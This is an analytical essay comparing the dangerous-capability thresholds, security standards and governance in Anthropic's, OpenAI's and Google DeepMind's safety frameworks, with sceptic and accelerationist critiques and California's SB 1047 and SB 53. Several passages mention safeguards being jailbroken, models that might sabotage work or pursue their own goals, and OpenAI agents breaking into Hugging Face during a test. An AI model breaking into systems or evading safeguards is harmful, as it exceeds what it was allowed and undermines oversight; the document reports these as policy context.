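Anthropic sets its thresholds in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), Google DeepMind in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), and OpenAI in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which the company began rewriting in August 2026.

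| A model reaches the threshold if it | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with known biological or chemical weapons | "Significantly" helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them | High: gives "novices" meaningful help in creating them | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Helps with new weapons | Replaces scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | No separate threshold |
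| Helps with cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: attacks many hardened systems without human help | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Speeds up AI research | Replaces the whole research staff, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: outdoes human researchers, or brings progress at five times the 2024 pace | "Substantially" accelerates AI progress, or automates any Google team that improves AI |

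The companies disagree about which dangers need a threshold. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed cyber operations for further study, partly because defenders might use the same abilities. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, arguing that it doesn't fit the company's definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies have to come from society. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi replied that the need for a response from society doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

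### Words that sceptics and pessimists read differently

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons depends on the word "significantly". In Active Site's laboratory trial, people with models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than people without them, but more of those with models reached most of the intermediate steps. A sceptic who takes significant help to mean that more people finish the job would say the models fell short of the threshold. A pessimist who thinks it's enough for beginners to get further than before could say the models may already have met it.

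Anthropic said in 2025 that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a list of abilities that would lead it to add protections, but it considered the list sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The public therefore cannot see the list that clarifies what "significantly" means in the published threshold.

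OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Both descriptions include a biology graduate, who would know more than most participants in the trial. Sceptics who cite the trial may therefore be relying on the failures of people less knowledgeable than those the thresholds describe. But graduates would probably also do better with the internet alone, so testing them wouldn't necessarily show more uplift.

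Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" can be read in two ways, and its glossary doesn't define "severe". Forecasters thought that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, the annual chance of a major outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the increase would mean 400 more expected deaths a year. A pessimist can say the model has crossed the threshold because it makes a severe event more likely. A sceptic can argue that 400 expected deaths fall short of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

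The word "novel" causes similar problems, and in May 2026 Anthropic rewrote the threshold that uses it. Until then, a model had to significantly help, for example, a moderately funded team with experts create weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. Now the damage need only be comparable to Covid-19, which makes that part of the threshold easier to meet. But the model must also replace a world-leading specialist of a kind of whom only a few hundred exist, and the team must be able to use it for the whole project, from design to release. A model that solved the design problem but not the release would alarm a pessimist and still fall below this threshold.

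A model reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity if it can automate complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Nobody was defending the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview took over in AISI's test, so a sceptic would say that the network wasn't reasonably hardened. A pessimist might answer that many real companies are no better protected, and that a model can also reach the level by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter to attackers.

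### Older tools and rival models

How much a model helps depends on what people could have done without it. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. In 2025, Anthropic's baseline for weapons was the online resources of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from moving further away as models improve. If developers compared each model only with the previous one, ten successive models could each raise an attacker's chance of success by a fifth without seeming to make much difference, but together raise it about sixfold.

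A sceptic can object that attackers aren't limited to what was available in 2021. Someone who can already use a rival's unprotected model gains little from another one, so protecting the second model prevents little harm. Google DeepMind accepts this reasoning when it judges safeguards. If other public models are similarly capable and poorly protected, it considers the risk added by its own release likely to be low.

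OpenAI allows itself a narrower exception. It may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Pessimists have good reason to worry about such comparisons. Suppose the first unprotected model raises the annual risk of a major epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, the figures in the biosecurity experts' conditional forecast. A second or third model with the same abilities may add almost nothing. Each later developer can truthfully say that its own contribution is small, although the risk is five times what it was. OpenAI's conditions make this reasoning harder to exploit, but a developer can easily have better safeguards than a rival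 that has none.

### How Anthropic's AI-research threshold changed

Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint, so reaching it would prompt more testing but no longer automatically require stronger safeguards. At the same time it added a threshold for AI research, which it has since reworded at least four times.

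| Version | What a model or its effects must amount to |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Significantly advancing AI development |
| March 2025 | Lower threshold: fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Upper threshold: "dramatic acceleration" |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or doubling the pace of progress expected without significant help from AI |
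| July 2026 | The same, except that progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much |

The phrase about two years of progress in one began as a calculation. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. It estimated that better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold a year, and improvements made after the main training about 3-fold. Multiplying these gives roughly 35-fold a year. Two years of progress at that rate is 35 times 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

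In 2025, a model would have crossed Anthropic's lower threshold if it could do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic would then have had to apply ASL-3 security and explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic removed this threshold in February 2026. It added a category for widely used models that might sabotage sensitive work, but this covers only some of the same danger.

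Anthropic described its April changes as mostly clarifications, but by then it was measuring progress against what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose ordinary research would have slowed to half its former pace, and AI tools kept it at the old pace. Progress would be twice as fast as without the tools, which would meet the April requirement. In July, Anthropic said it wouldn't count this case, because the benefits of AI might merely continue to offset the slowdown. It also began to require that further acceleration be "likely", whereas in April it only had to be possible.

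To a pessimist, Anthropic moved the threshold from automating one junior employee's work to automating that of the entire research staff in about a year, just as models were getting closer to it. Anthropic can answer that it is looking for the start of dramatic self-improvement, which automating a junior job might not cause. It concedes that this has "proven difficult to operationalize". Someone who doubts that faster programming leads to faster progress has reason to prefer the July version, which depends more on results.

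The definition also determines when some of Anthropic's other promises apply, so raising the threshold postpones more than one kind of protection. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses this threshold. Its promise to delay work when it has a clear lead applies only if it has such a model or will soon have one. The requirement for outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports depends on the same definition, though Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times.

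Developers might reach different conclusions from the same facts. If automation tripled the pace of AI progress, that would probably meet Anthropic's doubling test, but it would not meet OpenAI's Critical test, which requires a fivefold increase that lasts for several months. Google DeepMind's test requires only that progress has accelerated "substantially" from historical rates, so the company might respond earlier than either.

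### How much security is enough

People can also disagree about how strong the safeguards should be. RAND grades the security of model weights on five levels, based on how capable an attacker each should stop. Level 4 should withstand most routine operations by the world's leading state hacking groups.

Google DeepMind recommends security level "2+" for models that cross its weapons or cyber thresholds, which is RAND's second level plus extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. For weapons, Google DeepMind reasons that the people who would gain most from a stolen model are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. But someone more skilled could steal the weights and pass them on, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging.

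Google DeepMind's argument about cyberattacks will appeal to harm sceptics. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal a model useful for such attacks, but thinks defenders could automate their work and society could adapt, so higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. It recommends security level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress and level 4 for those that can automate whole research teams. These are only recommendations, and the company can accept a lower level if its security matches what similar models have elsewhere.

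Anthropic defines its ASL-3 security standard by naming the attackers it should stop. In March 2025, these were criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most insiders and untargeted state hacking. The standard did not cover state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic or about ten exceptionally capable non-state groups. In May, the month it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders. It argued that widespread misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model didn't affect the risk much. A pessimist may find this argument reasonable but still dislike that Anthropic narrowed the standard in the month it first had to meet it.

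Anthropic's 2025 policy required at least ASL-4 security, which should stop state-backed thieves, for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Since February 2026, Anthropic has listed security roughly equal to RAND's level 4 among its recommendations for the whole industry, for both new weapons and automated research. It lists its own plans separately. For new weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. For automated research, its plans include funding "moonshot" security projects and keeping comprehensive logs of its AI development.

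Google DeepMind also says the whole field must adopt level 4. Both companies have a point, since securing one model does little good if a rival leaves an equally capable one unprotected. But until somebody enforces an industry-wide standard, an optimist gives up nothing by endorsing it and a pessimist gets no protection from it.

Anthropic would set even the recommended security level according to the strongest likely attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime wouldn't have to guard against theft by each other. So two people who agree about a model's abilities could still disagree about how much security it needs because they expect different levels of cooperation between rival countries.

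OpenAI requires a list of security practices for High models, such as strict limits on staff access and regular outside audits, without tying them to RAND's levels. In 2025 it had no security standard for Critical models and promised to halt their development until it had one. The newsletter article *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap. When Astra approached the Critical level, OpenAI halted only the work that didn't meet its new requirements. A developer that writes the standard when a model is already near the threshold has the best information about the model, but also the strongest reasons to choose a standard it can meet quickly.

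### How hard misuse should be

Anthropic's 2025 policy said that, after testing, attackers should be "highly unlikely" to "consistently" obtain help that "greatly" increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. It didn't set a number of testing hours or a pass mark, because the right level would depend on other defences, such as how quickly staff could fix a jailbreak. The 2026 version calls for a strong case from developers that users can't easily get around the safeguards "reliably" and "sustainably".

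A sceptic can say that the 40-hour jailbreak of Anthropic's biological safeguards was neither reliable nor sustainable, since it was later patched. A pessimist can reply that AISI's testers have found a way past every system they tried, so a determined attacker can expect to find another. Both would learn more from knowing how long a typical attacker would need to find a jailbreak and how long one usually keeps working.

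OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A developer could argue that its safeguards meet this standard because the model refuses dangerous requests, monitors would catch offenders in time, or only trustworthy people have access. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform. This gives them a definite test, but OpenAI doesn't publish a single pass mark that applies to all releases.

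Google DeepMind also considers how often people have tried to misuse models, and may accept weaker safeguards if attempts are rare. So even after a model has crossed the capability threshold, harm sceptics can argue for weaker safeguards on the grounds that few people want to commit mass murder. Pessimists will answer that a record without catastrophes is poor evidence about a new capability.

### What makes an argument strong enough

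Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy contained more fixed rules. In October 2024 it removed a sixfold safety buffer, a requirement to spend 1 percent of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities, and a requirement that its board approve tests in advance. It had found that its best tests changed too often for advance approval, and thought fixed tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms. Since February 2026 it has also stopped listing in detail the safeguards that future models will need, and instead asks a developer to make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control.

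Requiring developers to argue that their safeguards are adequate can demand more than a checklist does. A developer could install every listed control and still leave an obvious way to misuse the model, which a good argument would have to address. But Anthropic admits that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. A timing sceptic might accept several failed attempts to misuse a model as a strong argument, while a pessimist might want evidence that nobody could succeed.

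The burden of proof also matters because, when the evidence is inconclusive, a rule that applies unless a developer can prove safety leads to the opposite decision from one that applies only once the developer finds danger. Anthropic gave Opus 4 ASL-3 protections in 2025 because it couldn't show that the model was far enough below the threshold. Under Anthropic's 2026 wording, the AI-research threshold counts as met only if the company determines that a model or the pace of progress meets the test. OpenAI took a more cautious approach to Astra, adding protections while saying it could not "rule out" a Critical capability.

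### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They usually inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only afterwards. Each year Anthropic commissions outside reviewers to check whether it followed its main procedures, but they don't judge whether the results were safe.

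OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he appoints decides. OpenAI's leadership chooses the group's members for one-year terms and can act without its advice. The board can reverse a decision. At Google DeepMind, an "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before a release, but the framework doesn't name its members. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, another newsletter article, welcomed the 2026 update overall but said that its governance section was thin and that outsiders had few ways to hold the company to account.

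All three companies therefore judge their own safeguards, and laws such as California's largely let them choose their own thresholds as well. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. For now, its outside reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't stop a release. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve their selection.

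### Whether smaller questions are easier to settle

Supporters of conditional commitments can reasonably call this progress. People can test how long a jailbreak takes to find or whether a model can break into a hardened computer, but they are unlikely to settle by experiment whether AI will destroy civilisation. Anthropic's July revision grew out of an argument about a specific case, in which AI speeds up progress but the overall pace is no faster than before. Readers may dislike the revision's answer, but they can compare it with the previous version. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold was also specific enough for further tests to settle whether Astra had reached it.

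Critics can answer that the most important decisions are now harder to see. Few people who follow the public debate will notice a change from "could" to "likely" in a table, let alone know what is on a confidential list of biological capabilities. Anthropic must disclose when it removes material from a Risk Report, but the missing details may be the ones outsiders need. Until July, it promised to share the complete reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic has a good reason to protect information that could help an attacker, but restricting access leaves fewer people able to check its reasoning.

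The critics' complaint applies more to safeguards than to capabilities. AISI can test a model's cyber skills without sharing Anthropic's or OpenAI's views about the future, and other testers can question its results. But no test can determine how much remaining risk is "acceptable" or "sufficiently minimized". Without the stated limit on risk that Campos asked for, a sceptic and a pessimist can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the developer should release the model.

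## What risk sceptics and accelerationists say about conditional rules

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor write that experts' worldviews differ too deeply for more evidence to bring the two sides together. They see why policymakers would naturally seek a compromise, but think it is "unlikely to work".

They argue that a precaution against one danger can make another worse. If a superintelligent system might escape human control, a government should want only a few companies to have powerful AI, so that it can watch them closely. If the main danger is people using AI against each other, the government should want powerful AI spread widely, so that nobody gains too much power. A compromise between these policies could protect poorly against both dangers.

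Their argument is about AI policy in general, and part of it doesn't apply to a conditional rule, which leaves models below the threshold alone. But once a model crosses the threshold, the rule usually requires safeguards of a kind they distrust.

### Why these harm sceptics prefer resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" broadly for policies that limit who can get powerful AI. These include licences, bans on publishing model weights, and making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They also include training a model to follow a central policy when it decides which requests are safe, which is close to how developers get models to refuse help with weapons. A harm sceptic could therefore agree that a model had reached a threshold and still object to what the commitment required next.

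Some risk sceptics think nonproliferation would fail because the methods for building capable models are widely known and costs keep falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce it. They also think it would create single points of failure. If thousands of products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And a country that had relied on restricting access to a capability would be unprepared if someone leaked the model's weights.

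They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from an attack, whatever its source. Restricting dangerous materials and laboratory equipment would hinder a bioterrorist who learned from a chatbot as much as one who learned from a website. Karnofsky had similarly conceded that strict controls on made-to-order DNA could make some weapons infeasible.

Against cyberattacks, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defenders having the same tools as attackers. Their May 2026 follow-up, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, points out that for years, free programs have found software flaws faster than any human. Defenders benefited because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds taking down leading shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals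 and power grids are at real risk now.

Those are plausible examples of the weakly defended networks that AISI thought Claude Mythos Preview could attack. Building resilience helps them only if it happens before they are attacked, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the US government's efforts underwhelming. A pessimist can reply that holding a model back is most valuable while hospitals are still unprepared.

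Narayanan and Kapoor would also refuse to fill in the worked example's table. They say nobody has a set of similar past events, or a precise enough model, from which to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The wide spread of estimates in the 2023 forecasting study, even among the sceptics, supports this. Narayanan and Kapoor also say the policies could do more harm than good.

Instead of a calculation, they want policies that people with very different values can accept and that do no harm if the underlying assumptions turn out to be wrong. They also hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, this principle motivated many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

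A conditional rule does better on this test than an immediate ban because the restriction rests on a measured ability, but it probably doesn't do well enough for them. Their 2026 essay treats government action as more extraordinary, and so harder to justify, the more it relies on anticipated harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A legislature could pass a threshold by the ordinary process, but the law would still restrict a developer because of what a criminal might later do.

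### The measures they accept

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the disagreement to last, but they want governments to reduce uncertainty. They class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question.

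They would fund research on how malicious people use AI, which they think remarkably little is known about, and require better monitoring of AI's use and failures. They would have officials tell researchers what kinds of evidence would help officials make decisions. They also recommend collaborations between researchers with opposing worldviews, like the one the Forecasting Research Institute ran. METR and Karnofsky wanted evidence about what a model can do, whereas most of this evidence would be about what happens once people have access to it.

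They also support early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which they expect to help however AI turns out. For now, they would also cautiously promote open models while improving governments' "readiness to change course". This readiness is the closest they come to a conditional commitment, but they don't name a capability that would require the change or say what the new course would be.

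By 2026 they were fairly relaxed about voluntary tests before release, which they thought could give defenders more time to prepare. They also accepted that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They worried more about where such measures might lead, and challenged supporters to say whether they would later ban open models or require approval for every release. A published threshold partly addresses this worry because it ties particular restrictions to particular abilities, but it offers little reassurance if whoever sets it can rewrite it at any time.

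### The common-ground statement

Separate groups published *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates rapidly. That November, members of both groups set out eleven points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

Most of the eleven measures both camps agreed on would apply from the start, and none is a rule that requires safeguards once a model shows a named capability. Frontier developers would have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors would examine models during and after training. Both camps also want governments to watch for rapid, secret improvement in AI, but they don't say what a government should do if it finds it.

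They agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* team adds that handing over important decisions might make sense later, if someone has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. This reverses the usual conditional rule, because the restriction applies from the start and evidence can lift it.

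The statement, published in Asterisk magazine, grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025. Participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Both camps thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor expected those scores to be weak evidence of whether AI could do the corresponding jobs. If a threshold depended on such a benchmark, a model could cross it on schedule without changing anyone's mind.

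They do agree that their framework will have failed if AI that can do virtually everything people can do is developed and deployed within a decade. A pessimist would want to know much sooner, and the two camps were working together on measures that might distinguish earlier between the futures they expect.

The *AI 2027* side has not accepted the rest of the framework. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that governments can set some risks aside as speculative or delay preparing for those that aren't immediate. The common-ground statement avoids that dispute, as conditional commitments do, but through audits and disclosure, which apply without a trigger.

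### Dean Ball and the case for regulating late

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is more sceptical of regulating AI early than of powerful AI arriving early. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at at least 80 percent. He thought a model was unlikely to turn on humanity, but he took misuse seriously. He mocked the idea that it would be enough to hold a terrorist liable for causing a pandemic, and said AI companies had a responsibility to reduce such risks.

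Ball thinks that democratic governments are meant to react to problems, and that laws written too early can lock in a bad path. He gave the example of models that learn new skills after release. If a developer achieved this by letting a model read a vast amount of text at once, he thought the rules would need little change. But if the model could keep updating its own weights, the risks would be very different. This is a serious difficulty for conditional commitments, because people may be able to define a condition today without yet knowing what response it will require.

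He makes exceptions for well-defined threats. Quantum computers are expected to break today's encryption, so he thinks governments were right to adopt stronger encryption in advance. He puts biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same group, although he thinks their solutions are less clear. Several developers already have thresholds in these areas.

Ball's change of mind looks much like what METR hoped for. He opposed SB 1047 from the start. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he argued that its supporters had not met the burden of proof and that more regulation might follow. Within about a month of the final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that worked through problems step by step. Ball tried it and concluded that superhuman mathematics or programming was within sight. He later supported SB 53, a narrower California law passed in 2025.

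o1-preview was only part of the reason Ball changed his mind. He also credits conversations with supporters of the first bill, SB 1047, and the second bill required less. Even after the governor vetoed SB 1047, Ball told a Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was a good idea. He also hadn't said beforehand which result would persuade him, so an optimist with a different impression of o1-preview had no reason to change position with him.

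His support for SB 53 also doesn't commit him to any particular threshold, because the law lets each company choose what goes into its framework (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, instead of regulating particular models or uses. A company would then have duties before any of its models reached a threshold.

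Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, objected that a government that waits until it can see a risk clearly may not have time to build the institutions it needs. He also thought early rules would give officials a chance to learn from mistakes. Ball replied that he would bet his own money on a forecast he held with 60 or 70 percent confidence, but wouldn't impose a policy on millions of people on that basis. To a pessimist, this means having no rule in place for a danger that is 60 or 70 percent likely.

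In a debate with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, hosted by Shapira, Ball doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the US government. He may be right about releases, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, which required no decision to release them.

### Accelerationists and opponents of a pause

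Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023, the same month Karnofsky explained his compromise. Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that a death AI could have prevented is a form of murder. He listed existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas he blamed for demoralising society. His general argument against delay also applies to capability thresholds, though he didn't discuss them. If a model could help cure diseases, people may die while its developer waits for safeguards, even if the danger is real.

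How much a delay matters depends on its length. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. Ball argued in June 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026) that developers must recover their costs in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay hurts. If that window lasts four months (an invented figure), 27 days is more than a fifth of it. Losing that much time would be expensive for a company, but we can't infer from it how many patients were waiting.

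One opponent of a pause in the 2023 debate put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2 percent. This person thought a worldwide halt would probably fail, but that if it succeeded, there was a 30 to 40 percent chance of tyranny, because only something like a world government could enforce it. The opponent also expected safety research to stagnate without new models to study. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had produced mostly theory, much of which the opponent considered useless or misleading.

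A critic replied that an ordinary treaty with inspections is very different from a world government, and that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had worked fairly well. The opponent accepted that such a treaty was possible but still thought a halt would very likely need global government. Another participant preferred to audit large computing clusters in real time without stopping anyone's work, and thought this would place very little burden on the leading companies.

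This opponent was arguing against a worldwide halt, and a single company's promise to pause doesn't require a world government. The objection applies more strongly to a conditional treaty, because inspectors would have to start tracking chips and monitoring data centres before any model became dangerous enough to trigger a halt.

Other accelerationist objections are much broader. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that prominent figures in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the Future of Life Institute's campaigning as "doomerism" that will slow innovation and help China. That is a reason to oppose almost any rule that slows innovation, but it doesn't address what they would do about a model that a rival could steal and use against them. An accelerationist worried about China has a good reason to want strong security for model weights,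 whatever they think of other safeguards.

### The objection from open models

Under Karnofsky's proposal for the Carnegie Endowment, a well-designed commitment would not affect models below the threshold. Developers could keep publishing the weights of those models, which is a concession to people who fear a general ban. The dispute over open release would then be limited to the few models that crossed the threshold.

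It doesn't remove their objection, because the most capable open models are the ones they most want to protect. Ball first entered AI policy to defend open models. He worried that a few AI companies might become overwhelmingly powerful, and thought widely available models would be a counterweight. He publicly defended open models mostly on the grounds of innovation, an argument he thought people would accept more easily. In 2025 he also allowed that open models might be a terrible idea, and said nobody knew enough yet to tell.

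Narayanan and Kapoor add that a closed model's advantage doesn't last. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. If one developer withholds a dangerous capability, defenders gain at most those few months before someone else publishes a similar model. To gain more time, a government would have to stop other developers from publishing too, which is the escalation Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

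Both sides start from the fact that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. Pessimists conclude that a developer must be sure before publishing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that some weights will leak or appear elsewhere anyway, so society should prepare for a world in which everyone has them. A threshold can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how much a delay of a few months is worth. The delay helps a software company that can repair a flaw in a week far more than a hospital that needs two years to replace its computers.

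A disclosure law is easier for developers and defenders of open models to accept. *SB 53 FAQs* says the bill did not penalise open developers for failing to report incidents they couldn't have known about, and required an emergency shutdown procedure only to the extent that they still controlled the model. These limits make the law less useful to a pessimist worried about what happens after a model is released.

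### Whether safety rules protect the leading companies

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would favour it over smaller companies, which economists call regulatory capture. He was objecting to state regulation of AI in general, but the accusation also fits conditional rules, because leading developers wrote the first ones and helped define what counts as a good safeguard.

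A May 2026 newspaper article that called for mandatory safety audits drew a similar charge. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* described the audits as a "regulatory moat" and complained that one of the article's two writers was paid by Anthropic, which was already organised to comply. The economic logic is sound, because the same audit cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $1 million audit (an invented figure) would take 0.2 percent of revenue from a company earning $500 million a year, and 10 percent from one earning $10 million.

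The history of SB 1047 fits the charge less well. a16z, the investment firm Andreessen co-founded, and the start-up investor Y Combinator each sent open letters against the bill with hundreds of start-ups, according to From the New World, a newsletter hostile to it. But Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* points out that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill too, which is evidence against it being a plot by the largest companies. xAI supported it, and Anthropic eventually did too.

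Lawmakers can also reduce the burden on small companies. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold addresses the complaint about start-ups better than it addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that restrictions on access will concentrate the market, even if nobody intended them to.

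### Changes of mind during 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 unsettled the optimists in government. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, describes the administration as staunchly in favour of innovation until Mythos changed the terms of the debate. The Civitas Institute reports that the White House then considered reviewing models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said a process like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines before sale might be necessary.

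This supports the idea that a striking capability can move people who had resisted safety rules. But nobody had agreed on the response beforehand. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* criticised the White House for intervening over Mythos without a specific legal power to block a release or a concrete threshold for doing so. Ball called the result an improvised form of licensing. An accelerationist who dislikes unpredictable officials might prefer a published threshold, because a developer could at least anticipate the restriction.

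Ball wanted something more orderly. In *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed a voluntary scheme that Frazier and Ball had proposed to let the government "kick the tires" of new models. That same month, Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, wrote the newspaper article that The Dossier attacked, *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough* (Ball, 2026). They warned of "immediate risks to national security" and, according to a summary by AI Law Wiki (2026), recommended mandatory audits of frontier models and tighter controls on chip exports.

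Ball had told 80,000 Hours that governments could do small things but knew too little yet for ambitious ones. Mandatory audits go further than the disclosure law he supported in 2025, though they don't require a developer to stop at a threshold. He has since announced on The Cognitive Revolution (*Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*) that he will build a team to shape OpenAI's policy on frontier AI, so he now has a stake in the rules he writes about.

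Others agreed that the danger was real but did not accept the proposed remedy. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) asks where a risk arises and whether a proposed rule addresses it there or simply gives officials power over AI in general. After Mythos, Narayanan and Kapoor still wanted most of the effort to go into resilience, and warned that each new model would bring demands for further restrictions.

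## Votes, signatures and surveys on conditional rules

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers of the most advanced AI models to release one that posed too great a risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 the legislature passed SB 53, which mainly requires those developers to publish their plans for dealing with such a model, and Newsom signed it. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and several of the same companies and trade groups lobbied on each, so comparing them gives some idea of what opponents of a conditional rule were willing to accept.

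### What each bill required when a developer found a risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to secure it, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that set out a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If there was an unreasonable risk of such a harm, the developer could not release the model or use it for much besides training and testing.

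The ban was conditional, but its condition was a level of risk, whereas Karnofsky's tripwire is an ability. A harm sceptic could accept that a model could coach a novice and still argue that the risk was reasonable. The ban also let the developer continue training. A timing sceptic had more to object to, because the other duties, including a yearly outside audit from 2026, applied to all models above the size limit, even harmless ones.

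SB 53 applies in full to developers that train models of the same size and earn more than $500 million a year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, calls it a "very light-touch approach". The law doesn't set any thresholds or safeguards itself. Each developer must publish a framework that includes its own capability thresholds and explains what it does about the risks it finds and how the results of its risk assessments affect its decision to release a model. It must also publish summaries of those assessments.

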